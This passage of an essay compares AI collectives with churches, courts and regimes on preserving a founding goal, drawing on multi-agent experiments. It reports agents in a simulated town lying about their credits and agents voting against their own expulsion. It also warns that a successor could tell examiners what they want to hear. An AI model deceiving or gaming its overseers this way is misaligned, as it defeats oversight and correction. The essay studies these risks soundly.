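The timing also matters in the very long run. According to the paper, the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one or two billion years, so a civilisation that stopped before it could leave would die out. A collective with modest ambitions might still accept that outcome.

Newman thought that refusing to develop a doctrine could corrupt it. His examples are the Samaritans, who kept the books of Moses but would not add the Prophets, and the Sadducees, who rejected the resurrection of the dead, which he found already implied in Exodus. Both groups appeared faithful. Jews and Samaritans would each dispute parts of this account, but Newman's point applies to the collective. If someone has already duplicated Ann, a policy of not thinking about duplicates leaves the duplicate unprotected.

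### A frozen interpreter

If neither tests nor stagnation is acceptable, a collective could refer every hard case to one stored model and accept its decisions. *Newman on Infallibility* (Dulles, 1990) describes how Newman similarly came to want a final authority. As an Anglican he called infallibility the fundamental flaw of the Roman system, but he then argued in the *Essay* that the Church needed an infallible teacher. Newman writes in *On the Antecedent Argument in behalf of Developments in Christian Doctrine* that people read scripture in contrary ways, and that those who agree today will separate tomorrow unless some supreme authority holds them together.

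Newman also answers the objection that a guide's infallibility is useless if believers have only probable grounds for thinking it infallible. He replies that it makes perfect sense to trust someone because they are probably never wrong. This is right, but the grounds can't come from the guide's own rulings. Newman found them in God's promises to the Church, whereas a collective would have only the record of how its interpreter was trained and tested.

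That record may not settle new cases. Suppose the founders train two interpreters on the same ten thousand decisions, starting from different random weights, and both learn to decide all of them correctly. One then permits the deletion of Ann's duplicate, and the other forbids it. If the founders freeze one interpreter, it will give the same ruling in a thousand years when given the same briefing, but so would the other if they froze that one instead. At most one of them is faithful to what the founders wanted, so a perfectly consistent interpreter could have been wrong from its first ruling.

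The founders might answer that the goal is whatever the interpreter rules. Justice Robert Jackson took a similar view of his own court in 1953, when he wrote that it was infallible only because it was final. Final rulings end disputes and let everyone plan. But this answer would replace the goal of protecting persons with the goal of obeying a particular file about persons, much as de Blanc's agent might pursue its sensor readings instead of the world. Anything the founders cared about but never put into words would survive only if training happened to capture it.

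Freezing the interpreter would still remove one cause of human doctrinal change, the replacement of an institution's members. In 1928 the Supreme Court ruled that tapping a telephone line was not a search, because the police had not entered anyone's house. In 1967 the Court, with entirely different members, abandoned that reasoning. Turnover alone would not have changed a frozen interpreter's answer, but if it had started with the 1928 answer, it might still hold that wiretapping is not a search.

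While the founders are still around, they can reduce the risk by questioning several candidate interpreters about strange cases and rejecting any whose answers appal them. This would protect Ann's duplicate if one of the founders thought to ask about duplicates.

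## The absence of generational turnover

A frozen interpreter would never retire, whereas every human institution has to replace its members. In Catholic teaching, only a bishop can ordain priests. Marcel Lefebvre was 82 when he consecrated four bishops in 1988, and without them the Society of St. Pius X would eventually have run out of priests. By 2026 two of the four had died, and the society consecrated four more. Both breaks with Rome therefore came partly from the need for successors.

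An AI collective could keep its founding members for as long as it had computers to run them. How much this would help it preserve its goals depends on how much of the change in human doctrines comes from new people replacing old ones, and on whether AI systems could do without successors.

### Replacement and changes of mind

Replacement changes an institution only if the newcomers differ from the people who leave. Suppose a church has 1,000 priests who each serve for 40 years, so 25 leave and 25 join every year. If 90% of those leaving accept a teaching and only 70% of the newcomers do, acceptance falls by half a percentage point a year. After 40 years it reaches 70%, although no priest has changed his mind.

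The alternative to generational turnover is that existing members change their minds. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, tested how often American adults do this. They used the General Social Survey, which had interviewed three groups three times each, about two years apart. All three groups answered most of the 183 questions, which gave 536 sets of answers to analyse.

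Researchers have compared two models of how a person's answers to a survey question change over repeated interviews. In the settled model, the answer at interview t is y(t) = a(t) + U + e(t), where a(t) is the general level of answers at the time, U is the person's fixed baseline and e(t) is a temporary disturbance. The updating model adds a term ρy(t−1), so part of any change carries over to the next interview. Under the updating model, a person's answers should be more alike after two years than after four, whereas under the settled model the gap between interviews shouldn't matter.

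The settled model fitted better in 71% of the sets and the updating model in 16%, with the rest inconclusive. The updating model fitted better in all three groups only for the questions about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it.

Four years is a short time, however, and a person could hold one view for a decade and then change it permanently. The results also varied by subject. About 90% of the sets on gender and on social trust favoured the settled model, but half of those on religious behaviour, such as churchgoing, showed updating. This exception makes the result harder to apply to churches, although people can go to church less often without rejecting its teaching. An earlier paper by the same two sociologists, *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal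 Culture Using Panel Data*, found that lasting change was somewhat more likely among younger people and in public behaviour.

Longer surveys show more change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), the sociologist Philipp Lersch used six long-running surveys from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes and values. People changed lastingly over their lives, but these changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change rather than how much. Across 609 survey items, change within a person was common but generally small.

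Small changes can matter to an institution if they all go in the same direction. If a thousand priests each become slightly more relaxed about divorce, they may differ from one another as much as before, but the church's practice will have changed.

Fiction gives a rough idea of how the two causes compare over a longer period. *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) analysed 10,830 works published between 1880 and 1999. The author's year of birth better explained 54.7% of the variation that time could explain, and the year of publication better explained the rest. Authors changed how they wrote during their careers, but much more slowly as they aged. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, based on 140,000 books, likewise attributes many trends to the turnover of authors and other trends to writers learning from one another.

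A court can need both new members and changed minds to reverse itself. In 1940 the US Supreme Court ruled eight to one, in a case brought by a family of Jehovah's Witnesses, that a public school could expel pupils who refused to salute the flag. Three years later it ruled the opposite way by six to three. Of the six, three had changed their minds, two had joined the Court since 1940, and one had dissented in 1940. Without the two new judges there would have been only four votes of the five needed, unless the judges who left had also changed their minds. Without the three who switched there would have been only three.

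Generational turnover causes some of the change in human institutions, perhaps about half of it in some fields. An institution whose members never aged would probably change more slowly, but I would expect its doctrine to keep changing.

### When rulers die

A doctrine sometimes depends more on one person than on a generation. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2005) observes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that China began to move towards a market economy after Mao did. He calls succession the key to how long a totalitarian regime lasts. While free countries exist, a regime that keeps its future leaders away from foreign influences falls dangerously behind its rivals, but if it exposes them to those influences, they may stop believing in the system.

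On Econlib (2010), Caplan goes further and argues that Stalin, in Gorbachev's position, would have murdered a few million people and kept power. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, on Bet On It, he explains that later leaders are milder because revolutions select for true believers. Joining a party already in power takes much less faith than risking prison for it.

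In *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, Wiblin and Harris (2018) report Caplan's estimate of an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had never aged. Their guest, Anders Sandberg, disagreed. He had used databases of political leaders to estimate how much age adds to an authoritarian ruler's risk of losing power. Such rulers last about 12 years on average, and he estimated that they would last about four years longer without ageing. Most of them fall to the ambitious people around them, who would be just as dangerous to a ruler who stayed young.

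If the risk of losing power were the same every year, rulers who lasted 16 years on average would have only about a 0.2% chance of lasting a century. But Sandberg also says that the risk is high at first, falls as rulers eliminate rivals, and later rises again, partly because of age. The rulers most likely to keep a doctrine fixed are those who have survived the early years, and for them ageing matters more than the average suggests. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) examines authoritarian rulers since the Cold War who had held power for at least 20 years. Death in office was the most common way they lost power, at 31%, ahead of protests at 24% and coups at 10%. Among those aged 65 or over who had concentrated power in their own hands, half died in office.

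In the year after one of these long-serving rulers left office for any reason, the same regime continued in 45% of cases, a new authoritarian regime took over in 31%, and democracy followed in 24%. Kendall-Taylor's *When Dictators Die* concludes that death in office in particular rarely leads to a different regime. But Jones and Olken's *Hit or Miss?* (2009) compared successful and failed assassination attempts from 1875 to 2004 and found that killing an autocrat led, on average, to lasting moves towards democracy. Perhaps a natural death gives the ruling circle more time to agree on a successor.

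A ruling party can apparently become less repressive after a change of ruler and still keep its monopoly on power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression tends to ease in the five years after a ruler leaves, especially after long personal rule, although some of this may be a return to normal after an unusually harsh final period.

Established figures can also hold back change without coercion. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied life science fields in which an eminent researcher had died early. Afterwards, the researcher's collaborators published less in the field, while outsiders published markedly more and drew on different earlier work. If the researcher had never died, those outsiders might have stayed away much longer. An AI interpreter that kept its post forever could similarly deter members who read the charter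 differently.

### What succession means for AI

People keep changing software that never dies, as Hanson points out, and AI systems have at least three kinds of successor.

| Successor | What it inherits directly | What someone has to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| A new instance of the same model | The same weights | Whatever earlier instances learned on the job |
| A retrained version of the model | The old weights as a starting point | The goal, if training has disturbed it |
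| A newly designed model | Possibly nothing | The goal and everything else |

A new instance takes over whenever an old one fills its context or stops, which can happen several times a day. This is more like a shift change at a hospital than a new generation of doctors. A retrained model is more like a doctor who returns from years of further study with different opinions. A newly designed model comes closest to a new generation, but it may differ from its predecessor far more than one human generation differs from the last.

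### What a chain of notes loses

Knowledge still goes missing in the case described in the table's first row, which looks the safest because the weights stay the same. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much is lost.

Liu used 56 small text games, or worlds, with hidden rules. In one, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The state of two of the lamps (off, dim, bright or blinking) indicates how to set the dials, but nothing on the screen explains this. Each life earns a score from 0 to 5 and ends when the player reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that ends play. The next life has the same rules but a different layout, so remembering a route doesn't help.

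The rules of each world fit into 300 characters. When Liu gave the six models a note stating them, each averaged at least 4.61. Without any information, none scored above 2.21. A low score showed that a model didn't know the rules, since every model could follow them when given the note.

Liu then compared a single agent that played eight lives and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that played one life each. Each agent in the chain wrote its successor a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had done after four lives. For the other two, it did only as well as the single agent after 2.5 and 3 lives.

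To find the cause, Liu ran further tests on three models, using the ten worlds where each had lost the most. Giving every new agent the full record of earlier lives removed the loss, within the margin of error, so changing the agent was not the cause. In another version, the next agent still received only 300 characters, but the agent writing them could read the full record. This recovered 70% and 82% of the loss for the two strongest models, and 40% for the third.

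Most of the loss therefore came from summarising summaries. In the strongest models' chains, a fact that was right in one note was still right in the next almost 90% of the time, but a missing fact turned up in the next note only about 15% of the time. Some rules become visible only when several lives are compared, but each writer had left out the observations it could not explain. Liu tried telling writers to revise the inherited note and to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out or left open, but this hardly helped.

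This experiment measures knowledge, not goals, and Liu's agents had no values to preserve. A collective could copy its charter word for word into every context instead of letting each instance summarise it. But its members would also learn how to apply the charter, and they would have to pass on what they learned through notes or records.

Suppose each AI instance that guards a city's water serves for a week. One notes some stomach complaints after heavy rain. Two months later another sees the same thing and writes that the cause is unknown, and a third leaves this out to save space. Someone who read all the logs together might realise that rain was washing farm waste into a well. If nobody did, people would keep getting ill even though the collective still had exactly the goal its founders gave it.

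People may be better at this kind of handoff. Liu based the design on an earlier experiment in which human players of unfamiliar video games each left messages for the next player. These chains of players learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. The two experiments are only loosely comparable, because the human players could pass on a route, while many of Liu's rules took more than one life to work out.

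Handing over the full record would keep the collective's knowledge, but it would also pass on any bad example in the record, like the trading history that led newer models to drift. Liu's version with a separate note is a reasonable compromise, since the instance that acts doesn't need to see the record. But the instance that writes the note does see it, and could still pass on a bad instruction in 300 characters.

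### Training a more capable successor

Copying a model copies its limits as well as its goal, so a collective that wants a more capable member has to train the existing model further or build a new one. Further training starts from weights that already contain the goal, but it changes those weights and could change the goal too. A model with a new design may not be able to use the old weights, because they fit only the network they came from.

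The collective can't transfer the goal directly from the old model to the new one, since current models don't keep their values in a separate file. It has to produce the goal again. It could train the successor on the charter and its predecessor's decisions, or design a system that pursues an explicitly written goal. Either way, the collective would face its own alignment problem.

The collective would have some advantages over a seminary. It could train a thousand candidates, question each of them on ten thousand cases, keep the best and delete the rest. The predecessor could also examine every candidate itself, whereas a church's founders can't examine clergy trained centuries later. But a successor that was much more capable than its examiners might give answers they couldn't evaluate. If its goal was different, it might also work out what they wanted to hear. A seminary faces less of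 this risk because even its clever students are not usually more capable than the whole faculty combined.

New priests grow up among parents, friends and films that the church does not choose, while a collective could choose every document its successor learns from. That control might limit outside influence, but a model that learned only from approved documents might know too little to be useful. Caplan's totalitarians have the same problem with their future leaders. It would be worst for a collective with strong rivals.

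The more successors a collective builds, the less likely it is to keep its original goal. If each transfer to a successor has an independent 1% chance of changing the goal, the chance that the goal stays the same through 100 transfers is about 37%. A collective that built a successor every ten years would make 100,000 transfers in a million years. To have a 90% chance of keeping its goal throughout, it would need a failure rate of about one in a million per transfer.

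An AI collective needs a new design only while a better one is possible and worth having, so it need not build successors at a steady rate. A church, by contrast, needs new priests in every generation because people die at about the same age, however good its teaching is. If progress ended after 20 upgrades, and each had a 1% chance of failing to preserve the collective's goal, the goal would have an 82% chance of surviving them all, whether the collective then lasted a thousand years or a billion. Most of the risk would come early, when the collective was building new designs quickly and had the least experience transferring its goal.

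AI systems would still go through succession, but they might eventually be able to end it, which is a real advantage over human institutions.

### Refusing to build one

A collective could avoid the risk by never training anything again, but a rival might then overtake it, and its members would be limited in what they could learn. If the weights never change, everything new has to go into notes and records, which can't contain a rule that no instance has discovered.

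Liu's four weaker models failed to work out the rules of most of the worlds, even when a single agent remembered all eight lives. They scored between 1.6 and 2.7 marks lower than when they were given the rules, while the two strongest models scored only about half a mark lower. More lives might have helped, but a collective that kept its founding model forever could run into a new kind of pollution that its members would never understand.

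The weaker models did almost as well as the strong ones once they had the rules, which suggests that the founding model could stay in charge while the collective built more capable systems only as advisers. An imperfectly aligned adviser would be less dangerous than an imperfectly aligned ruler, provided it really had no power to act.

The founding model would then have to trust explanations it could not have found for itself, much as a snapshot has to trust its briefing. An agent in Liu's worlds could test a 300-character rule in its next life, but a plan for defending the city against a rival is much harder to test in advance. After enough good advice, the founding model might approve whatever the advisers proposed and end up like the Dutch monarch, who kept the title while ministers governed.

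Delaying a successor looks better to me than permanently refusing to build one. A secure collective could keep its founding model for a century while it studied how to transfer a goal, and it would lose only the progress it might have made in that time. But a collective under pressure from rivals would have to build its first successor when it was least ready.

### Replacing members who have strayed

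Turnover can protect a doctrine as well as change it. Suppose 1% of an institution's faithful members stray from its doctrine each year and never return. Without turnover, a third of the members will have strayed after 40 years and 63% after a century. Now suppose one member in 40 retires each year and every newcomer starts out faithful. The strayed share never rises above about 29%, because at that share strayed members retire as fast as others stray.

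Nobody has to work out who has strayed for this to happen, and nobody has to dare to remove them. Nikita Khrushchev served Stalin for decades, and in 1956 he denounced him for abandoning Lenin's principles. He could hardly have done so while Stalin was alive. (Whether he was restoring the founding doctrine or departing from it is another matter, and communists split over it.)

Turnover brings an institution back towards its doctrine when newcomers learn from the founding text or from faithful teachers. If they learn from whoever happens to be a member, they will be as likely as existing members to stray from the doctrine from the start, so turnover won't help.

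Regular resets could do what retirement does, and much faster, but they would not bring in anyone new. Sandberg suggests term limits for people who never age, perhaps of a century in any one job. A term limit would change little among copies of one model, because each successor would have the same weights and would misinterpret the goal in the same way.

A collective could check for misreadings of its charter by training some members separately, from the same charter but different random starting weights, and rotating them through the important posts. Any disagreement with the older members about the charter would show that at least one reading was wrong. This would also bring back the ordinary risk of turnover, since the newcomers might be the ones who had misunderstood.

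## Fast coordination among copies

When members disagree about what a charter means, each side will act on its own reading unless something reconciles them. Coordination here means agreeing on a ruling, spreading it to every member, and enforcing it against those who ignore it. Human institutions have often been slow at all three, which has helped to split some of them.

### A council that started too soon

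In 428 Nestorius, the new archbishop of Constantinople, began to object to calling Mary the "God-bearer". He preferred "Christ-bearer" because he thought a human mother could not give birth to God's eternal nature. Cyril, the archbishop of Alexandria, replied that this divided Christ into two persons. Both men appealed to the creed bishops had adopted at Nicaea a century earlier.

In August 430 the pope ruled against Nestorius and asked Cyril to deliver the ruling. The ruling took nearly four months to reach Constantinople from Rome by way of Alexandria, and by then Cyril had attached twelve propositions of his own for Nestorius to accept. John, the bishop of Antioch, had been urging Nestorius to give way over the title. When John read Cyril's propositions, he thought them heretical and turned against Cyril.

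The emperor summoned both sides to Ephesus for June 431. John's party came overland from Syria and was late. Cyril opened the council without them on 22 June, and it deposed Nestorius the same day. John arrived four days later, gathered a few dozen bishops and deposed Cyril. John and Cyril made peace in 433, but the Church of the East, most of whose members lived in the Persian Empire, never accepted the verdict on Nestorius. In 1994 its patriarch and Pope John Paul II signed a declaration that recognised both churches' titles for Mary as expressions of the same faith.

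The delays gave a messenger time to add to the ruling and let each side commit itself publicly before hearing the other. But Cyril knew John was only days away and chose not to wait. If the roads had been better, he would have lost his opportunity, but he would still have wanted Nestorius removed.

### Spreading a ruling

An AI collective could place a ruling word for word in every member's context within seconds, without an intermediary who might change it. Splits caused by late arrivals or altered messages should therefore be rare.

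The length of a delay matters less, though, than how much each side can decide while it lasts. Bishops travelling to a council decide very little on the way, but a thousand instances that lost contact with the rest for an hour could make many thousands of decisions and treat them all as precedents. If a collective spread beyond the solar system, coordination would be slow again, because light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star.

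Copies may also need fewer messages than people. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, used an automated search to find rules for six agents gathering materials in a simple grid world. Compared with a constitution that told the agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, the best rules cut communication from 62.2% of actions to 0.9% and tripled productivity. The rules were specific instructions, such as to deposit resources immediately, so the agents had little to discuss. However, gathering wood raises few questions of interpretation, and a collective would need to communicate mainly about cases its rules did not settle.

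### A creed on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026, lets only AI agents post, although people own and run the agents. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed nine days of activity, in which 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts. The median time to a first comment was 16 seconds.

Within days the agents had set up 50 communities about religion. The most notable, Crustafarianism, looks like a doctrine that formed at machine speed. It had a lobster god called Lorb, five tenets, a theory of consciousness as moulting, and a promise that memory would persist through backup files.

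It was small, with 153 posts and 51 subscribers. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents shared beliefs or merely reproduced patterns from their training data. The name somewhat supports the second explanation, since it closely resembles Pastafarianism, a parody religion that has been popular online since 2005. People may also have influenced it. Activity on the site followed the waking hours of the agents' owners, and 13.7% of agents showed signs that one owner was running several of them together.

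If the agents had really shared a creed, we would expect them to have corrected one another about its tenets and argued over new cases. But across Moltbook, only 4.1% of the pairs that interacted did so in both directions, and 88.8% of comments replied to the original post rather than to another comment. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied the site when it had over two million registered agents. They found that agents barely changed what they wrote in response to votes or to the agents they had talked to, and that the site developed no lasting leaders or shared memory.

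A message can therefore reach an agent in seconds without influencing it. Moltbook's agents had different owners and no instruction to agree, so messages would presumably have much more influence in a collective whose members treated rulings as binding. Crustafarianism is evidence that AI agents can produce a creed quickly, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they could keep it.

### One interpreter or many

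A collective could let one central interpreter decide every disputed case. Every member would then get the same answer at the same time, and no rival council could meet, but a mistaken ruling would also reach everyone at once. The collective could instead have many instances vote on each case or discuss it until they agreed. This is slower and can end in deadlock, but one misleading context could not mislead the whole collective.

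The protection depends on the instances making different mistakes. Suppose 101 judges vote on each case, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least 51 of them are, and the chance of that is

P = Σ C(101, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(101−k) ≈ 1.2 × 10^−24,

where the sum runs from k = 51 to k = 101 and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 101. If the judges had decided a million cases every second since the Big Bang, they would still have about a 60% chance of never having made a mistake.

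Now suppose the judges are copies of one model, and 2% of cases mislead every copy in the same way. Each copy is still wrong 10% of the time overall, so it errs independently in about 8.2% of the other cases.

| Number of judges | Majority wrong if all errors are independent | Majority wrong if 2% of cases mislead every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.03% |
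| 101 | practically never | 2.00% |

The majority is wrong in at least 2% of cases however many copies vote, and adding more than about nine copies barely reduces the error rate. The same error can affect every copy, just as a faulty software update can ruin every stored copy of a file, but here nobody would see anything break.

The vote count would also be misleading. All 101 copies agree in the 2% of cases that mislead everyone, while about eight usually dissent in the other cases, so about 99% of unanimous verdicts in this simple model would be wrong. Real cases vary in difficulty, and copies would rightly agree on the easy ones, but unanimity on a hard question should make a collective suspicious. A rabbi in the Talmud held that a court must acquit a defendant in a capital case if every judge votes to convict.

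In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI lawmakers to make correlated errors because developers will probably build them on a few base models. An AI that drafts laws and an AI that judges cases could therefore have the same quirks, even though they appear to be separate.

Copies can also make the same error because they read the same briefing. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, put five agents in charge of a simulated fishery and let them write laws as short computer programs, preview the effects and vote. Rehm then showed one law, which could expel a member, to voters from eight models. The share of votes in favour was 8% when the preview named a member whom the law would expel at once, and 55% when the expulsion would come only in a later round, so that the preview showed no effects. Showing voters the full program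 did not close the gap, although most of them could describe the expulsion in their own words. Whoever designs the ballot may therefore influence the result more than any number of extra voters.

### Agreement without a vote

Copies might also settle on an answer without voting, by interacting in pairs. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and asked each to pick a name from a list of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one name by about the fifteenth round.

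Some names won far more often than others, even with models that had no measurable preference when they chose for the first time. The bias arose from how the agents reacted to their histories, so testing a single copy before its first conversation would not have revealed it. In a version with only two names, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time. When it had played Q and then M, and again failed to match both times, it went back to Q only 45% of the time.

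The conventions also varied in how many dissenters it took to overturn them. Ashery and colleagues let a group settle on one name and then added agents that always used the other. With Llama 3.1, the group abandoned the weaker name without any dissenters. With Llama 3, one dissenter in a population of 48 (2%) was enough to overturn the weaker name. The most robust convention, in groups running on Llama 2, held until dissenters made up 67% of the population. A single drifted instance that never changes its position could therefore have a large effect in some collectives and almost none in others.

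*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, March 2026) describes a similar game in which agents reached agreement without rewards or a right answer. One agent gives a label for an object, and another adds it to its memory. By chance, some labels come up more often at first, and the listeners treat them as evidence of what to say next. Tanaka calls this memetic drift, by analogy with random changes in gene frequency in small animal populations. Memetic drift could produce a departure that founders would reject, but it needn't.

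The size of the group determined whether luck or bias chose the winner. When eight copies of GPT-4o chose between "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run. With 800 copies, "Cat" won consistently because the model very slightly favoured it. In Tanaka's mathematical model, the chance that the favoured label wins is roughly

1 / (1 + e^−Γ), with Γ = mNh/α.

Here N is the number of agents, h is the strength of the bias, m is the number of labels in each message, and α is how far a listener moves towards what it has just heard. If h = 0.01, m = 1 and α = 0.5, the favoured label wins 54% of the time among eight agents and practically always among 800.

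The effect of memory is less clear because Tanaka gave agents the same ten-message memory in every experiment. In the model, luck matters more when agents move further after each message. A longer memory would probably make each message count for less, so bias would affect the outcome more and luck would affect it less.

Larger groups also needed more conversations to agree. In groups of 2 to 32 agents, the number grew roughly with the square of the group's size. If that continues, a group 100 times as large needs about 10,000 times as many conversations, or 100 times as many per agent. A central interpreter avoids this problem because it can announce a ruling to a million instances as easily as to ten.

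Names are arbitrary, whereas there are reasons for and against counting Ann's duplicate as a person. But the founders' goal may leave those reasons almost evenly balanced. A large collective that discussed the case could then settle on whichever answer its training happened to favour slightly, and each copy might take the others' agreement as confirmation.

### Agents that amend their own rules

A few experiments have let AI agents change a whole set of rules. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days, with ten agents in each. The agents could propose rule changes at the town hall and pass them with 70% of the vote. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

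| Model | New constitutional articles | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 15 | 3 |

The Claude town added about two articles a day, on subjects such as a tax on inaction and standards for testing claims. Norway has averaged about one and a half constitutional amendments a year since 1814. Some of the town's articles may have applied the original rules to new situations without changing a founding goal. Still, a collective that can legislate this fast has many more chances to go wrong. Kolt adds that rules could change too quickly for outsiders to know the current law.

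The towns also illustrate the choice between using copies of one model and mixing different models. In the Claude town, 98% of the votes were in favour, which looks more like one judge voting ten times than like debate. The mixed town voted more than any other, but only around 55% of its votes were in favour. Mixing models is the obvious way to reduce correlated error, but it seems to make agreement harder. Formal agreement did not guarantee good conduct. The Claude agents committed no crimes under the town's rules, but they told the most proven lies, usually by claiming to have run out of credits when they had some left.

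These figures come from one representative run of each town. Akkil and colleagues say repeated runs had the same general character but different numbers, so the difference between 15 articles and 12 means little.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents wrote for themselves with rules from an automated search. In one of its games, six agents chose each round how many of their ten tokens to put into a shared pool, which was multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Every ten rounds, the self-governing agents could propose amendments and pass them by majority vote. The rules from the search stayed fixed and told agents to contribute all ten tokens and to pay to punish anyone who gave less.

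The fixed rules did better at first, scoring 0.47 against 0.38 on a combined measure of productivity, survival and harm. When the multiplier dropped to 0.75, every contribution destroyed value. The fixed rules still required agents to contribute all ten tokens and scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 for the self-governing agents and 0.51 for agents with no rules. A collective that froze its rules to prevent drift would risk the same failure whenever its circumstances changed.

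Unlike the agents in all these experiments, the copies in a goal-preserving collective would share one goal by design. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that true AI societies do not yet exist, partly because a society's members need interests of their own that can conflict with the group's. Copies that shared one goal would not meet this requirement. The naming games, where agents had almost nothing to disagree about, may therefore be a better guide to such a collective than the simulated towns, where agents competed for credits to stay alive.

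### Enforcing a ruling

An operator can shut down or reset an instance in a moment, whereas the Vatican has been trying to discipline the Society of St. Pius X for decades. Yet a collective that governs itself by voting may be reluctant to use this power.

In the 30 runs where Niranjani and colleagues let agents write their own rules, no group proposed that members pay to punish one another. The researchers attribute this to agents' reluctance to make rules that could penalize themselves. That may be too strong, because some groups did propose penalties, such as a 5% charge for contributing too little, and only ten of the runs used the game that offered paid punishment.

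Rehm found a similar reluctance in the fishery, whose harshest version could not feed all five agents. Across all versions, 16.9% of proposed laws had a preview that named a member to expel, but only 1.6% of these passed. Self-interest partly explains this, since agents running on Qwen 3.5 122B voted for their own bills 85% of the time when the preview named someone else, but 3% of the time when it named them.

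Letting one agent enact laws alone removed the reluctance but did not clearly solve the problem. In the harshest version, the share of communities that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 2.5% to 15%, but the difference was not statistically significant. A shared reserve of fish raised the share to 27.5%, almost always without an expulsion.

Instances that cared only about the shared goal might not mind which of them kept running. The fishery offers some support for this, since one sentence of framing could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. But whoever wrote that sentence could then decide which members the collective would give up.

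If a collective overcame the reluctance, it might enforce its rulings too thoroughly. Kolt warns of "perfect enforcement", in which AI systems detect and punish every minor violation. People who want to challenge a law in court often have to break it first. The US Supreme Court was able to reverse its flag-salute ruling in 1943 because some families in West Virginia had kept refusing to salute. A collective that reset every dissenting instance within seconds would never find out if a dissenter was right.

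### Fast messages, slow adoption

Fast coordination prevents splits between copies that would have agreed if they had heard each other in time. It would do much less to prevent a split such as one over which snapshot counts as the founder, where each side already understands the other. It also spreads errors when all the copies share a mistake or defer to an interpreter that has made one, because no copy is left to object.

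A collective can announce a ruling quickly and still adopt it gradually. Suppose a bad ruling takes 30 days to show its effects. If a thousand instances adopt it at once, they follow it for a combined 30,000 days before anyone notices. If ten instances try it first while the others wait, the total is 300. Norway's constitution imposes a similar delay by requiring an election between the proposal of an amendment and the vote on it. Two readings would coexist for a month, which is a small schism, but the collective could end it by resetting ten instances.

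A trial works only if the mistake has visible effects. If the ten instances wrongly concluded that they were permitted to contaminate a reservoir, people would fall ill and the other instances would notice. If they wrongly concluded that Ann's duplicate was not a person, they would delete some duplicates. Other members of the collective who were inclined to make the same mistake would see nothing wrong in the month's records.

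## Direct inspection of internals

Records show what an instance did, but not what it was aiming at. Human institutions have the same problem with their members. A church, for example, has to infer from what a priest says and does whether he believes the creed. An AI collective could also examine a member's internal computations while it works.

### Testing what people believe

Around the year 112, Pliny, a Roman governor in what is now northern Turkey, had to determine which people brought before him were Christians. He told them to offer wine and incense to the emperor's statue and to curse Christ, because he had heard that true Christians could not be forced to do either. The test could not detect Christians who were willing to pretend in order to avoid execution.

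Oaths have the same weakness. England's Test Act of 1673 required anyone in public office to take communion in the Church of England and to deny a central Catholic teaching about it. The law was better at removing people with scruples than people who were disloyal. The king's brother James, a Catholic, gave up command of the navy rather than comply, but many Protestant dissenters took the communion once to qualify for office, then went back to their own chapels.

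Confession relies on the believer's own account. An examination shows whether a student knows a doctrine, but a student can know a doctrine without believing it. Judges at a heresy trial could compare a defendant's answers with what witnesses had heard, but that was only evidence of what the defendant had said.

In 1910 Pope Pius X required Catholic clergy to swear that dogmas do not change from one meaning to another, and very few refused. Half a century later, the bishops at the Second Vatican Council, most of whom had taken this oath, approved the reforms that Lefebvre rejected. Some of them may have sworn insincerely, but many presumably meant it, and either changed their minds or saw no conflict between the oath and the reforms. A perfect lie detector, used when they took the oath, would have caught only the insincere ones. Hidden dissent does cause doctrinal change, but probably less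 than sincere people reading the doctrine differently.

### What there is to inspect

A collective could inspect a member's weights, its internal activity and its written reasoning. The weights are complete but unlabelled. Internal activity consists of activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes from its context to produce its next token. Activations change with every input, so they could show how a water-guarding instance interprets a particular complaint.

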